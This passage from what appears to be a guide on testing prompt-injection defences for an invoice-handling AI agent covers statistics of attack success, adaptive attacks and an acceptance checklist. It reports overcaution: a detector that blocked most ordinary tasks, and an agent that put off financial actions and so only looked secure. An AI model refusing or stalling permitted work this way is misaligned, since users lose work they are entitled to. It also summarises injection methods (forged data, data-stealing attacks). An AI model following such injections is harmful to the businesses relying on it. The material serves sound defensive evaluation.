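Suppose that an agent resists all 108 attacks in a test, as CaMeL's strict mode did with forged data. If each attack independently had a probability p of succeeding, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% confidence limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

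(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 108 attempts, the limit is about 2.7%. Other numbers of attempts give:

| Attempts with no success | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 108 | 2.7% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A true rate of 2.7% could still be serious. An attacker who made 25 independent attempts at that rate would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once, and sending 25 invoices takes very little effort.

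Repeated attempts are rarely independent, though. CAISI tried five attacks 25 times each on an agent running a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, all five attacks would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. Repeating one attack shows how much the model's behaviour varies, so testers also need different attacks to find out how many kinds it resists. CAISI also recommends reporting results for each attack goal separately, because running a malicious program does far more damage than sending a harmless email.

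The confidence limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. When Choi and colleagues tested an agent with AgentDojo's instruction injections, 2 of 935 succeeded, which gives an upper limit of roughly 0.7%. But forged data fooled the same agent about half the time. More runs of the instruction injections would have lowered the limit without revealing this weakness.

Changing the attacker's goal can have a similar effect. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injections, with three attempts allowed per case. Attacks with a fixed set of goals succeeded in 3.2% of cases, while attacks that aimed for an answer close to the correct one but containing an error succeeded in 36.7%. Gong and colleagues excluded errors that the model also made without an attack. A company should likewise run each job on a clean invoice first,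 or it may blame an injection for an ordinary mistake.

Small differences between rates need the same caution. Forged data succeeded in 50.0% of attacks against Llama Prompt Guard 2 and 49.1% with no added defence, a difference of one attack in 108. The 95% confidence interval for the 49.1% rate runs from about 40% to 58%.

A tester can learn more from the same number of attempts by running identical attacks before and after a change and looking only at those whose results differ. If six results differ and all six improved, chance alone would move all six in the same direction about once in 32 times. A single changed result is no evidence either way.

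### Success rates need utility beside them

An agent can have an attack success rate of zero because it refuses every invoice. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found nearly this result when they added data-stealing attacks to τ-bench, a benchmark of conversational tasks. An injection detector reduced attack success from 56.1% to zero, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 51.7% to 6.9%.

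An agent that hesitates can also look secure. In AgentDojo trials described in *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 with its default instructions, but the records showed that the agent had often put off financial actions because the request left out details. The researchers then told the agent that it had enough information to act, so that inaction would not be mistaken for resistance.

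A test report should therefore give utility without attacks, utility under attack and the attack success rate. The last two need not add up to 100%, since an agent may process the invoice correctly and also email the purchase order to a stranger. Papers also define utility under attack differently. Debenedetti and colleagues count a task as completed only if the attack had no side effects, whereas *SecOPD* describes the measure simply as success on the user's task.

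Even a balanced report on a fixed set of attacks can be too optimistic. Developers can adjust a defence until it stops every attack in the set, perhaps by recognising features those attacks happen to share. A real attacker can then change the attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported near-zero attack success. The company should ask someone who knows the defence, but did not build it, to look for weaknesses in the isolated copy. The confidence limits above do not cover an attacker who learns from each failure, so the report should state how much time and how many attempts the tester had.

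### An acceptance checklist

For the invoice agent, the company can reasonably require all of the following before it puts the agent to work:

1. The source inventory lists everything that reaches the model, and marker tests confirm its entries.
2. Markers in suppliers' text never reach the model that chooses tools. If the job requires that model to read such text, the company has written down which checks limit its actions.
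3. The harness rejects unknown steps, steps in the wrong order and undeclared fields, even when a script requests them in place of the model.
4. The log records each call the model requested, whether the harness allowed it, and exactly what the tool received.
5. The company repeats the tests after every change to the model or harness, including automatic updates, and compares both attack results and utility with the previous version.
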